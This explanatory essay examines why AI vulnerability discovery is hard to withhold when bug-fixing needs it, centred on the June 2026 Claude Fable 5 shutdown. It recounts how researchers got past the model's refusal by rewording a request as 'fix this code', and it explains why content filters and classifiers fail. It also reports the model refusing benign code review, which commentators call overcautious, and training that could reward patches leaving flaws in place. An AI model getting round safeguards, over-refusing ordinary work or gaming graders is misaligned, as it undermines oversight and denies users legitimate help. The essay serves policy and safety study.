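# Withholding an AI capability that ordinary tasks use internally: the case of software vulnerability discovery

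## How finding a flaw is part of fixing a bug

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program should not allow, such as reading another person's records. Attackers look for vulnerabilities to exploit, and the people who maintain software look for them so they can remove them. AI models can now search for vulnerabilities too, and the companies that provide the models would like to withhold this ability from attackers without taking it away from everyone else. This is hard because finding flaws is also a step in ordinary programming. A model that repairs faulty code has to find out what is wrong with it, and sometimes the fault is a vulnerability. Requests to "fix this code" played a part in the June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, but the problem concerns any provider whose models write code.

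### Bugs, vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A bug is a fault that makes a program behave differently from what its makers intended. A program that prints the date on an invoice in the wrong format has a bug, but an attacker cannot exploit it. A vulnerability has to matter for security, and CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, defines it as a set of conditions or behaviours that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Some vulnerabilities involve no faulty code and result from a careless configuration or an unexpected interaction between two systems.

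Official definitions don't clearly separate bugs from vulnerabilities. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*. Most require a weakness that somebody could exploit or trigger, but one covers any error in software that permits unintended behaviour, which would make nearly every bug a vulnerability. The narrower sense is more useful here.

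CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. The effect can be an intrusion or just a demonstration that the vulnerability exists. A proof of concept is example code that shows how to attack a flaw, and security researchers sometimes include one when they report the flaw. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw.

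### The wrong invoice

Suppose a web shop has a function that fetches invoices:

```
def get_invoice(number):
    return invoices.find(number)
```

The function takes an invoice number and returns that invoice without checking whose it is. MITRE's *CWE-639*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes almost the same case. In MITRE's version, the website shows each customer only their own invoices in a list, and the programmer has guarded against a different, better-known attack on the database. The function still returns any invoice whose number it receives, because the programmer did not consider every number that might be sent.

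A developer at the shop knows none of this. She has a few complaints from the help desk, so she writes "customers sometimes see the wrong invoice, please fix it" to an AI coding agent, a model that can open files, run commands and act on the results. Her message contains no security terms. Nobody could tell yet whether she has a security problem, because a page stored for one visitor and shown to the next would produce the same complaint.

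A competent agent first reproduces the fault by creating two test customers and requesting invoices as each of them until one receives the other's. It then traces the request from the web page through the code to the database, and arrives at the function above. There it finds the missing check and can explain that any customer who supplies a valid number gets the invoice, whoever owns it. With that explanation, the agent knows that the patch must add the check.

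```
def get_invoice(number, customer):
    invoice = invoices.find(number)
    if invoice.owner != customer:
        raise AccessDenied
    return invoice
```

Finally, the agent writes a test so that the fault cannot return unnoticed. The test logs in as one customer, requests another customer's invoice, and passes only if the shop denies the request.

Locating the cause was vulnerability discovery, although no one set out to find a vulnerability. CERT/CC uses that term for everything from targeted security testing to an alert user noticing something out of place during ordinary use. After the fourth step, the agent has the same information that a hired security auditor would have put in a report.

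### One capability inside another

In programming, a subroutine is a procedure that a larger procedure runs on the way to its own result. By extension, one capability is a subroutine of another when doing the larger task well involves doing the smaller one, whether or not the user asked for it. The definition includes "well" because an agent can sometimes skip the smaller task by doing the larger one badly. For example, it could stop complaints about a faulty invoice page by switching the page off, without understanding the fault.

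Research on automated repair supports the view that fixing bugs in general involves finding them. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, tested agents using three inexpensive models on 500 problems from Python projects and 854 from Java projects, each with a description of the problem or a failing test. In 88.6 to 99.4 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of bugs, agents given no hint about where to look opened a file that the reference fix had changed. The researchers also read 40 of these unaided runs. In 38, the agent went on to inspect tests, related functions or other code before settling on a location, and in 13 it revised its diagnosis of where the fault lay.

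The agents then received the results of six specialised fault-finding tools. Success rates changed by between −4.45 and +0.40 percentage points, and fell in 17 of 18 comparisons. Most likely, the agents were already finding the faults themselves, so the tools' results added little and did harm when they were wrong. Correct locations did reduce the amount of text the model had to process during the repair, by up to 39.2 percent. Adding a description of the bug's cause to its location could raise the success rate further, which suggests that understanding the fault helps with the repair even after the agent knows where to look.

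*SHERLOC* (2026), which presents another such tool, reports a larger average gain in repair success, 5.95 points, counting the tool's best result in each setting. The papers differ on how much outside help is worth, but they agree on the place of fault-finding in the work. *SHERLOC* describes it as both a bottleneck and a dominant share of the computation.

These were mostly everyday bugs. For security flaws, there is evidence from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a set of tests that scores agents separately on detecting, patching and exploiting flaws. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated the exercise with more agents but left out patching, arguing that EVMbench's own data showed that the difficulty of patching "largely reduces to detection difficulty". That may slightly overstate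 the case, because OpenAI found that agents also struggled to remove subtle flaws without breaking anything else, which is a difficulty in repairing flaws rather than finding them.

The agents that Shi and colleagues studied started from a symptom, as the shop's agent did. Searching a large program without a symptom to follow is harder, and a model could be good at tracing reported faults but mediocre at open-ended search. Bug-fixing therefore involves the same reading and reasoning about code as vulnerability discovery, but probably not everything that discovery requires.

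### What the patch and the test give away

Even if the agent returns only the corrected function, the correction reveals the flaw. The new lines compare the invoice's owner with the customer, so a reader can infer that the old version did not. MITRE's advice for this weakness, to check the user's privileges at every data access, likewise implies that the flaw is a missing check.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has had to plan for years around the risk that a patch will reveal the flaw it fixes, because it develops Firefox in public and a patch is visible before most users have received it. Mozilla's *Security Bug Life Cycle* mentions documented and suspected cases of outsiders watching incoming changes to pick out the security fixes. Developers used to disguise these fixes, but Mozilla's *Security Bug Approval Process* no longer relies on disguise, because AI tools can work back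 from most fixes to the root cause and the way to trigger it, and in many cases to a proof of concept. Mozilla's main protection is now to ship fixes fast. In its account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic makes the milder claim that attackers can sometimes build an exploit after seeing a security patch.

Tests can reveal more than patches do. The shop's test makes the forbidden request and checks that it fails. On the old code the same request succeeds, so the test also serves as a proof of concept. EVMbench uses this link between tests and attacks to grade patches. A patch counts as correct if the program's original tests still pass and the tests that carry out an attack now fail. Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs* tells developers to hold back a revealing test until the repaired release has been out for at least four weeks, but now only when the flaw is unusually hard to work out from the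 patch or to trigger. For other flaws, AI has often made the delay not worth the trouble.

### Where an attack goes further

A person who has read the shop's patch knows that older copies of the code have a flaw, but does not yet have anyone's invoices. CERT/CC distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance, which is a particular installation on a particular machine. That installation's settings may make the flaw harmless. An attacker has to choose a target that still runs the old code, build an exploit that works there, and reach the live system, which in the shop's case probably requires a customer account. The attacker then has to get the data out, preferably without being noticed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends that companies map each step of such attacks and identify where a model's help would remove a real obstacle.

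The work needed to turn a known flaw into an attack varies a great deal. The invoice flaw takes little work to exploit, and MITRE rates the likelihood of exploitation as high. Results for smart contracts conflict. In the original EVMbench results, the best agent detected 45.6 percent of the flaws, while the best score for exploiting a selected subset was 72.2 percent. EVMbench concluded that discovery was the main bottleneck. Peng and colleagues tested agents on 22 real incidents, all more recent than the models. The best agent detected 65 percent of the flaws, but no agent completed an attack in 110 attempts.

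The two tests had different requirements. Peng and colleagues gave no hints, and their agents had to gather the blockchain's state, prepare the funds and finish with a profit. Their trial was also small and used models from early 2026, so the zero result doesn't indicate what current models can do. It does show that a model can find a flaw without being able to use it, and that a score for "exploitation" depends heavily on how much of the attack the testers set up in advance.

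### Capability, behaviour and output

A capability is what a model can do, a behaviour is what it does when asked, and an output is what the user receives. The shop's agent has the capability to recognise a missing ownership check. Its behaviour might be to fix the function without comment, to fix it and add a warning, or to decline. The output might be only the patch, even though the agent's working steps, which the developer may never open, contain a full diagnosis.

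The Frontier Model Forum describes how companies measure the difference between a model's capability and its behaviour. They test the model before applying any safety measures, to find the most it can do in cybersecurity, and again afterwards, to find how much the safeguards limit it. In the Forum's assessment, training a model to refuse changes its behaviour but leaves the underlying capability intact, so further training can undo the change. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model is unable to do something.

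Some capabilities are mostly knowledge, such as knowing which versions of a product have which published flaw, or that number 639 in MITRE's catalogue stands for this kind of missing check. Others are skills, such as reading a function and working out what happens when it receives an unexpected number. The Forum's survey of tests makes a similar distinction between question-and-answer benchmarks for knowledge and practical tasks for capability. Finding the invoice flaw takes very little knowledge. A model that had never seen the catalogue could still work out that an invoice belongs to somebody and that the function ignores this, using the same skill that it uses to find a wrong total.

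### Where a provider can intervene

A provider can act on the request before the model answers, or on the output before it reaches the user. It can also retrain the model, which changes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Retraining can target the model's behaviour, so that it declines the request, or its capability, so that it can no longer fulfil it. The provider can allow more to users who have verified their identity. It can also design the product to limit how people use the model, for instance by offering a repair service that accepts code and returns a patch, with no open conversation.

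Companies combine several safeguards. Anthropic, which counts debugging among the benign uses it does not intend to block, runs automated filters alongside access controls, safety training and monitoring after the fact. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 essay from the AI security company Irregular, lists several options between allowing and refusing a request, including allowing it while monitoring the user or after some proof of identity.

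Wherever the provider intervenes, a safeguard can block a legitimate request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). The usual measures are the share of legitimate requests blocked and the share of harmful requests missed. Irregular holds that any policy will produce some of both errors, and lists debugging and code analysis among the activities that attackers and defenders share. The shop's developer and a thief with a stolen copy of the shop's code can type the same sentence about wrong invoices. A rule based on the text alone treats them the same way, so it either blocks the developer or helps the thief.

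## The Claude Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026

The Fable 5 dispute began when researchers at Amazon asked the model to review some code for security issues. It refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. Within days, the US government had imposed export controls and Anthropic had switched the model off worldwide.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use its strongest models to find and repair flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block the ones that look dangerous. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's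 Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable that week. They found a way around its safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on June 11 in a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called the administration that evening or the next morning. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the finding, and the agency replied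 that Fable's guardrails could indeed be removed.

On Friday, June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The company did not, and shortly after 5 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone.

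Export controls were an unusual way to restrict access to the models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had previously advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. The order cited a risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, but it applied to every foreign person in every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

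On June 26, the department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. According to DW, a letter seen by Reuters linked the decision to commitments from Anthropic, including one to proactively look for and address security risks.

### What the Amazon report contained

Amazon did not publish the report during the dispute and does not appear to have done so since. When Fable returned, the security chief of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's testers had helped Anthropic improve the safeguards, but she gave no details of the original tests. Outsiders' information comes mainly from Anthropic and from one expert to whom Anthropic showed the report.

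That expert was Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a co-author of the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Still, Anthropic chose her to read the text, and nobody outside the dispute has been able to check her summary against it.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers gave open-source code with known vulnerabilities, and new code in which they had planted flaws, to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, another Anthropic model. Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but responded to "fix this code", and after several manual steps the researchers had scripts for testing the patches. Anthropic later added that in one case Fable had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which Moussouris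 doesn't mention. The two accounts may describe the same output, since a script that tests a patch can also show how to exploit the flaw.

Moussouris argues that the second request worked because it was defensive. Defenders need a model to fix the bugs in a file, explain why each fix matters and write tests to confirm that the patch works, and in her view Fable did only this. She concludes that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because removing it would make the model worse at repairing code and checking the repairs. She expects the same to be true of every capable model, including foreign ones that US export controls do not cover.

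The link between finding and fixing can also count against Moussouris. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that an attacker could use the same request to find vulnerabilities. Moussouris denies that this was a "guardrail bypass", although her post opens by describing the paper as research on "guardrail bypass techniques". It literally was one, because Fable's response to the second request included much of what it had withheld from the first. It matters more whether the withheld information was dangerous.

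### The government's view

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, set out the administration's case on June 13. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model past its safeguards. Only those safeguards separated the public product from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. The government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and by Sacks's account Amodei refused. Sacks found it hard to see how a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could be minor.

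On this view, the seriousness of a bypass depends on what the safeguards block, and a few minor flaws in a test may be a sign that worse ones will follow. That would also explain why the government did not act against other companies' models. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* notes that the order did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar help with finding and patching vulnerabilities. An administration official told Axios that other models had not reached Mythos's level.

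Some of the anger was about Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. A source close to Anthropic gave a different account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that the first call included a demand to take the model down but no details of the problem, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

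The Amazon report was probably not the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials also reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says the White House did not bring this up when they discussed the jailbreak. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. This makes it hard to infer from the shutdown how dangerous officials thought "fix this code" was by itself.

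### Anthropic's comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, judged the bypass by the vulnerabilities it had been used to find. The company described these as few, minor and previously known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. It objected that a general standard of recalling models over such narrow findings would stop every provider from releasing new ones.

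Anthropic published the details on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its tests confirmed that "many less capable models" could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable had. It named Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the single exploit demonstration could reproduce it. They were these three, GPT-5.4 and four older or smaller Claude models (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5).

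If the comparison is right, the outputs in the report gave an attacker almost no help beyond what other available tools already provide. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and its post doesn't give the number of flaws or the prompts it used for the other models. But Amazon, which had the original report and took part in the review, welcomed the post and did not dispute the comparison.

The comparison is weaker evidence of what the same request could have produced on other code. Testing on known and planted flaws lets researchers check the model's answers, but it can't show whether Fable, asked to fix unfamiliar code, would also have revealed flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. That possibility should have worried the government most. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such capability, but the public accounts do not establish whether anyone tried it on code with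 harder flaws.

Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had over 40 signatories by the evening of June 14, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and about 100 by the next day, according to Kahn. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5, the Claude Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi could do similar reviews. They also complained that Fable's safeguards were already so aggressive that security workers had joked about them on launch day.

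The letter shows what practitioners thought of the available tools, but it can't corroborate Moussouris's summary, because by her account her colleagues had not read the report. The signatories mainly argued that Fable's abilities weren't special enough to justify the controls. That argument might not hold for a later model, whereas Moussouris's claim about repair would apply however capable the model was.

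*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the severity of the bypass as still contested two weeks into the shutdown. It recommended that the government set up a standing process to reproduce reported jailbreaks and test them on other companies' models before deciding how to respond. Anthropic did part of that work in its comparison, but published it only on the day the controls ended.

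### The classifier that brought Fable back

Anthropic considered the behaviour harmless but agreed to block it. Working with the government, it trained a new classifier that stops the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still provide some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined both the new safeguards and those in place when the department issued its order, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

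The 99 percent figure covers one technique. It doesn't measure how often Fable would reveal a flaw in response to other requests, or how many legitimate repairs the classifier blocks. On legitimate use, Anthropic said only that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and that it would try to reduce these errors.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable's users get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the exploit demonstration. So for the code in Amazon's report, the new safeguard may change which model does the work without keeping much from an attacker. It could matter more for harder code, where Fable might find something that Opus would miss, but legitimate developers with hard bugs lose that advantage too.

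### Is repair inseparable from flaw-finding?

The case supports the first part of Moussouris's argument, that a model able to repair such flaws can also find them. It is more direct evidence than the invoice example, in which the developer described a symptom. "Fix this code" describes no symptom, so Fable had to identify the problem itself. But the researchers had chosen code they knew to be faulty, so the model did not have to search a large program for the relevant part.

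Her prediction about the remedy was only partly right. Anthropic did manage to block the behaviour, but the block caused the kind of problems for ordinary debugging that she had warned about. We can't infer from either result what would happen if a provider removed the capability, because Anthropic left Fable's ability to find flaws in place and put a better filter around it.

The case can also be read as Anthropic having drawn its line in the wrong place. The policy it published after Fable's return is meant to block requests to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. The policy treats finding easier ones as low-risk, although the classifiers still block a large share of such requests as a safety margin. It classes debugging and the repair of "simple or already identified vulnerabilities" as benign. If weaker models could find everything in Amazon's test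 code, Fable's repair was acceptable and its refusal to review the code was a mistake, or at least deliberately overcautious. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the commentator thezvi similarly argues that the supposed jailbreak was the system working as intended.

This reading fits the published evidence better than the claim that Fable had leaked a dangerous ability. But it doesn't refute Moussouris, because a line between easy and hard flaws doesn't separate finding from fixing. If a file contains a subtle vulnerability that only Fable could detect, a patch would reveal it. The provider can then keep the flaw hidden only by blocking the repair too, or by letting the model return code that still contains the flaw. The policy's wording doesn't rule this out, since its list of benign repairs doesn't include repairs of hard flaws that nobody has identified yet.

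Developers can withhold a model's ability to find hard flaws and still let it patch one that a defender already knows about. She can describe the flaw and ask for a patch, and the model reveals little that she didn't know. Defenders who don't know about a hard flaw lose the model's help in repairing it, because the model would have to find it first.

A maintainer without access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, could miss many vulnerabilities. Mozilla has said that its Firefox team used Mythos to identify 271 vulnerabilities that it then fixed in a single release, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*. The weaker Opus 4.6 had earlier helped find 22 security-sensitive bugs in another release. The two efforts may have differed in scale and method, so the gap doesn't measure how much better Mythos is, and other models could probably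 have found some of the 271.

A line based on difficulty is also hard to apply. The words "fix this code" are the same whether the file contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that experts have missed for years. A classifier can look at the code as well as the request, but it may not be able to tell how hard a flaw is to find until the model has found it. That difficulty also changes whenever another company releases a better model. In June, Anthropic set out to block one technique that had exposed easy flaws, but its new classifier also caught more routine debugging, which Anthropic's own policy treats as benign.

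## Judging a request by its topic and wording

The simplest way to withhold vulnerability discovery is to refuse requests about vulnerabilities. A provider can use a topic filter, which blocks requests based on their subject or wording, or train the model to refuse them. In both cases, the decision depends mostly on what the user typed, and the user gets either a full answer or a short refusal.

Training usually starts from a written policy. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers turn the policy into examples, some of them machine-generated, and train the model to refuse or flag malicious requests. The model then also refuses requests that merely resemble the examples. OpenAI long used this approach. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues,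 2025) reports that under OpenAI's earlier policy on wrongdoing, a model refused any prompt that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing or came too close to doing so.

The shop developer's message, "customers sometimes see the wrong invoice, please fix it", is about billing. A filter on security topics lets it through, and the agent then discovers a vulnerability. The same filter might stop a student who asks what entry 639 in MITRE's catalogue means, although answering requires no skill at finding flaws. The capability a request calls on depends on the work the model has to do rather than on the topic. Amazon's two requests to Fable were worded differently, but both required it to find the flaws.

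A trained refusal could also take effect later, when the agent starts to mention unauthorised access in its notes. By then the agent has found the flaw, and stopping would mainly leave the developer without her patch.

### Topic, stated intent and technical content

A policy can instead judge a request by the user's stated purpose. Linder and colleagues asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for files that might hold passwords, download them and delete the activity logs. All three refused when the request had one introduction and complied when it had another, although the requested actions were identical. OpenAI found the same weakness in o3, a model it had trained to refuse. o3 answered in full when asked in neutral terms how to ignite a fireworks material from a distance, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information.

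A user's stated intent can justify a refusal, but it is a weak reason to comply, because attackers can easily claim a good purpose. Irregular's 2024 essay gives "In order to test for bugs in my own system" as an example of how a harmful request can be disguised. An admission of a bad purpose is more informative, because honest users have little reason to make one. Under OpenAI's newer policy, the model still refuses when a user expresses a clear intent to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

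The third basis is technical content, meaning what the model would do or provide if it complied. The two versions of the password request then get the same decision, regardless of how each is introduced. Linder and colleagues developed this approach at Irregular, and the company's paper *Same Request, Different Outcome* recommends it.

### Irregular's five dimensions

The framework weighs the harm that one response could do against the benefit to all legitimate users who send similar requests. Harm depends on how much the response raises an attacker's chance of success and how bad the attack would be. Benefit depends on how much the response improves security and how often defenders need it. Security experts rate each request on five dimensions and ignore its stated purpose. The last column of the table below shows their ratings for one benign request.

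| Dimension | What it estimates | Possible ratings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None or almost none, minimal, meaningful, full or near-full | None or almost none |
| Offensive risk | Likely and possible harm, assuming the user is hostile | Negligible, low, medium, high, critical to catastrophic | Medium |
| Technical complexity | Security expertise shown in the response | Non-expert, apprentice, practitioner, expert | Practitioner |
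| Defensive benefit | How far the response could improve the user's security | Negligible, moderate, significant, essential | Significant |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Extremely rare or never, quite uncommon, occasional, quite common, extremely common | Quite uncommon |

In the example, a user asks the model to review a company's DNS configuration, the settings that direct its web and email traffic. The model should suggest standard protections against forged addresses and emails if they won't slow things down much. Nothing in this task advances an attack, so the contribution is nil. The benefit is significant because the protections cover several kinds of attack. The work requires a practitioner, whom the framework defines as someone with roughly three to ten years' experience. The risk is nonetheless medium, probably because of the damage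 a hostile person could do with control of those settings.

Linder and colleagues offer three sample policies. Two use all five dimensions, and both allow the DNS request. The third uses only risk and benefit and requires the risk to be low, so it disallows the request. It leaves out the rating that matters most here, that the model would contribute nothing to an attack. The researchers say this policy is certain to be too restrictive, and they don't recommend any of the three, because the right balance depends on how much risk a provider accepts.

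A request to stop a network monitor from raising alarms about traffic to certain addresses gets the same ratings for risk, complexity and frequency, but it contributes slightly more to an attack and helps defenders less. Only the most permissive policy allows it.

The experts arrived at the five dimensions by looking for pairs of requests that had identical ratings but seemed to deserve different decisions. Lists of attack techniques sort requests by topic more finely, but they still group requests that seem to deserve different decisions. Three well-known lists put two requests about making software start automatically in the same categories, although one concerns Windows and the other a Cisco network device. The framework separates them because the Windows request is common and needs little expertise, while the Cisco request is rare, requires an expert and carries more risk.

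For code, the framework usefully distinguishes finding flaws from using them. The experts rated a scan for syntax errors as contributing nothing to an attack, and a scan for common vulnerabilities as contributing minimally. They rated the contribution as meaningful when the user also wants an exploit, and near-full when the user wants the model to find targets and attack them. They also judged that requests to find vulnerabilities and submit fixes are quite common among defenders. A policy built on these ratings would probably allow most repairs.

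The invoice message and "fix this code" are harder to rate because most of the technical content is in the code, not the request. The rating may depend on what the model finds, as with Anthropic's line between easy and hard flaws.

People also assign the ratings, which a provider would have to automate. Experts sometimes disagree about how much skill a task needs, and Linder and colleagues consider their own frequency ratings so subjective that data on real use should replace them. They describe the framework as structured expert judgment, not objective measurement. The framework considers each prompt alone, so it can miss an attack split into innocent-looking parts. They therefore call it necessary but not sufficient, and want providers to monitor sequences of requests too.

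### Limiting the detail of an answer

With safe completions, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI bases the decision on the answer rather than the request. The model learns to answer directly, give only high-level guidance (a safe completion), or refuse and suggest alternatives. Under the policy, the choice depends on whether a response would amount to "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. If a user asks about car thieves' most effective methods, the model may give a broad overview of well-known ones without working instructions.

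During training, one grader scores each answer's safety, *s*, and another its helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A very helpful answer that seriously violates the policy earns nothing because its safety score, *s*, is 0. A bare refusal is safe but has a low helpfulness score, *h*. The model scores highest when it gives as much help as the policy allows, and useful alternatives count as help.

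OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, including some about cybersecurity. On dual-use prompts, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3, but the two models differ in more than their safety training. In a controlled experiment that changed only that training, human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 percent. Safe-completion training clearly improved helpfulness in this test, but improved safety only slightly, if at all. OpenAI's detailed case study concerned biology, where a model can explain a principle and leave out the procedure.

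A patch is harder to make less specific, because code that only partly checks who owns an invoice leaves the invoices exposed. General advice to check ownership would reveal the flaw, as a patch does, but wouldn't fix it. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later method, keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives, but these are a poor substitute for working code.

The model could still return the corrected function and withhold any demonstration of an attack. That would be a reasonable safe completion for many requests, and it matches the distinction Irregular's experts drew between finding a flaw and writing an exploit. The test for the patch is more difficult because it also serves as a proof of concept. If the model withholds the test, the developer has less assurance that the patch works.

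The patch still reveals the flaw. If the policy classed the flaw as restricted information, training might reward a patch that left it in place, provided the helpfulness grader did not detect the failure. Safe completions are therefore much better at separating fixing a flaw from exploiting it than from finding it.

### Why filtering by meaning can't be complete

A better policy would reduce these errors, but theoretical work suggests that no filter can eliminate them. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) prove two limits on filters that judge a text's meaning, not just its wording. The first applies to programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour belongs to a permitted set, unless the set contains every behaviour or none. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because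 it assumes unlimited memory, but they cite malware detection as evidence that the problem remains hard in practice.

Their second result holds for texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can rewrite its output in any reversible way a user specifies, and that the filter can't determine which rewritings the user can reverse. The filter must also treat a rewritten text like the original, since the user can recover the same content from it. Under these assumptions, the filter must permit every output or none. Real models make mistakes when following such instructions, though tools that run code can remove many of them.

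A patch conveys nearly the same information as a report on the flaw, although nobody has disguised anything. To be consistent, a filter that forbids the report because of its meaning should also forbid the patch.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a related conclusion from the limits of computing power. Their main theorem covers filters that read prompts, can't see the model's internals, and run much faster than the model. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are encrypted messages that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation.

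Two further theorems cover any efficient filter, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of its input. Both require a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If the model has a public key that the filter also has, the proof assumes that public-key encryption exists.

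A fourth theorem applies to filters on outputs. For every model, there is a second model, about equally fast, and a standard of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. The theorem again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and also that the filter has no direct access to the standard of harm. A similar limit applies to filters that edit prompts instead of rejecting them, provided that a model's hidden watermark can survive the edits.

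Ball and colleagues prove that external filters must fail for some models. They conclude more broadly that external filters cannot make a model safe. They acknowledge that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but say that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks later.

### The assumptions after autumn 2026

These theorems depend on certain problems being hard, and in autumn 2026 AI systems solved or weakened several problems that researchers had thought hard. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the new algorithm doesn't extend to every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Its running time still grows faster than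 any polynomial, so it doesn't rule out one-way functions or public-key encryption. A proof that P equals NP, meaning that every problem in NP can also be solved quickly, would rule out both, but that question was still open on December 3, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not published the methods, so outsiders have had to use the US National Security Agency's advice to infer what is affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's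 earlier guidance already preferred the alternatives.

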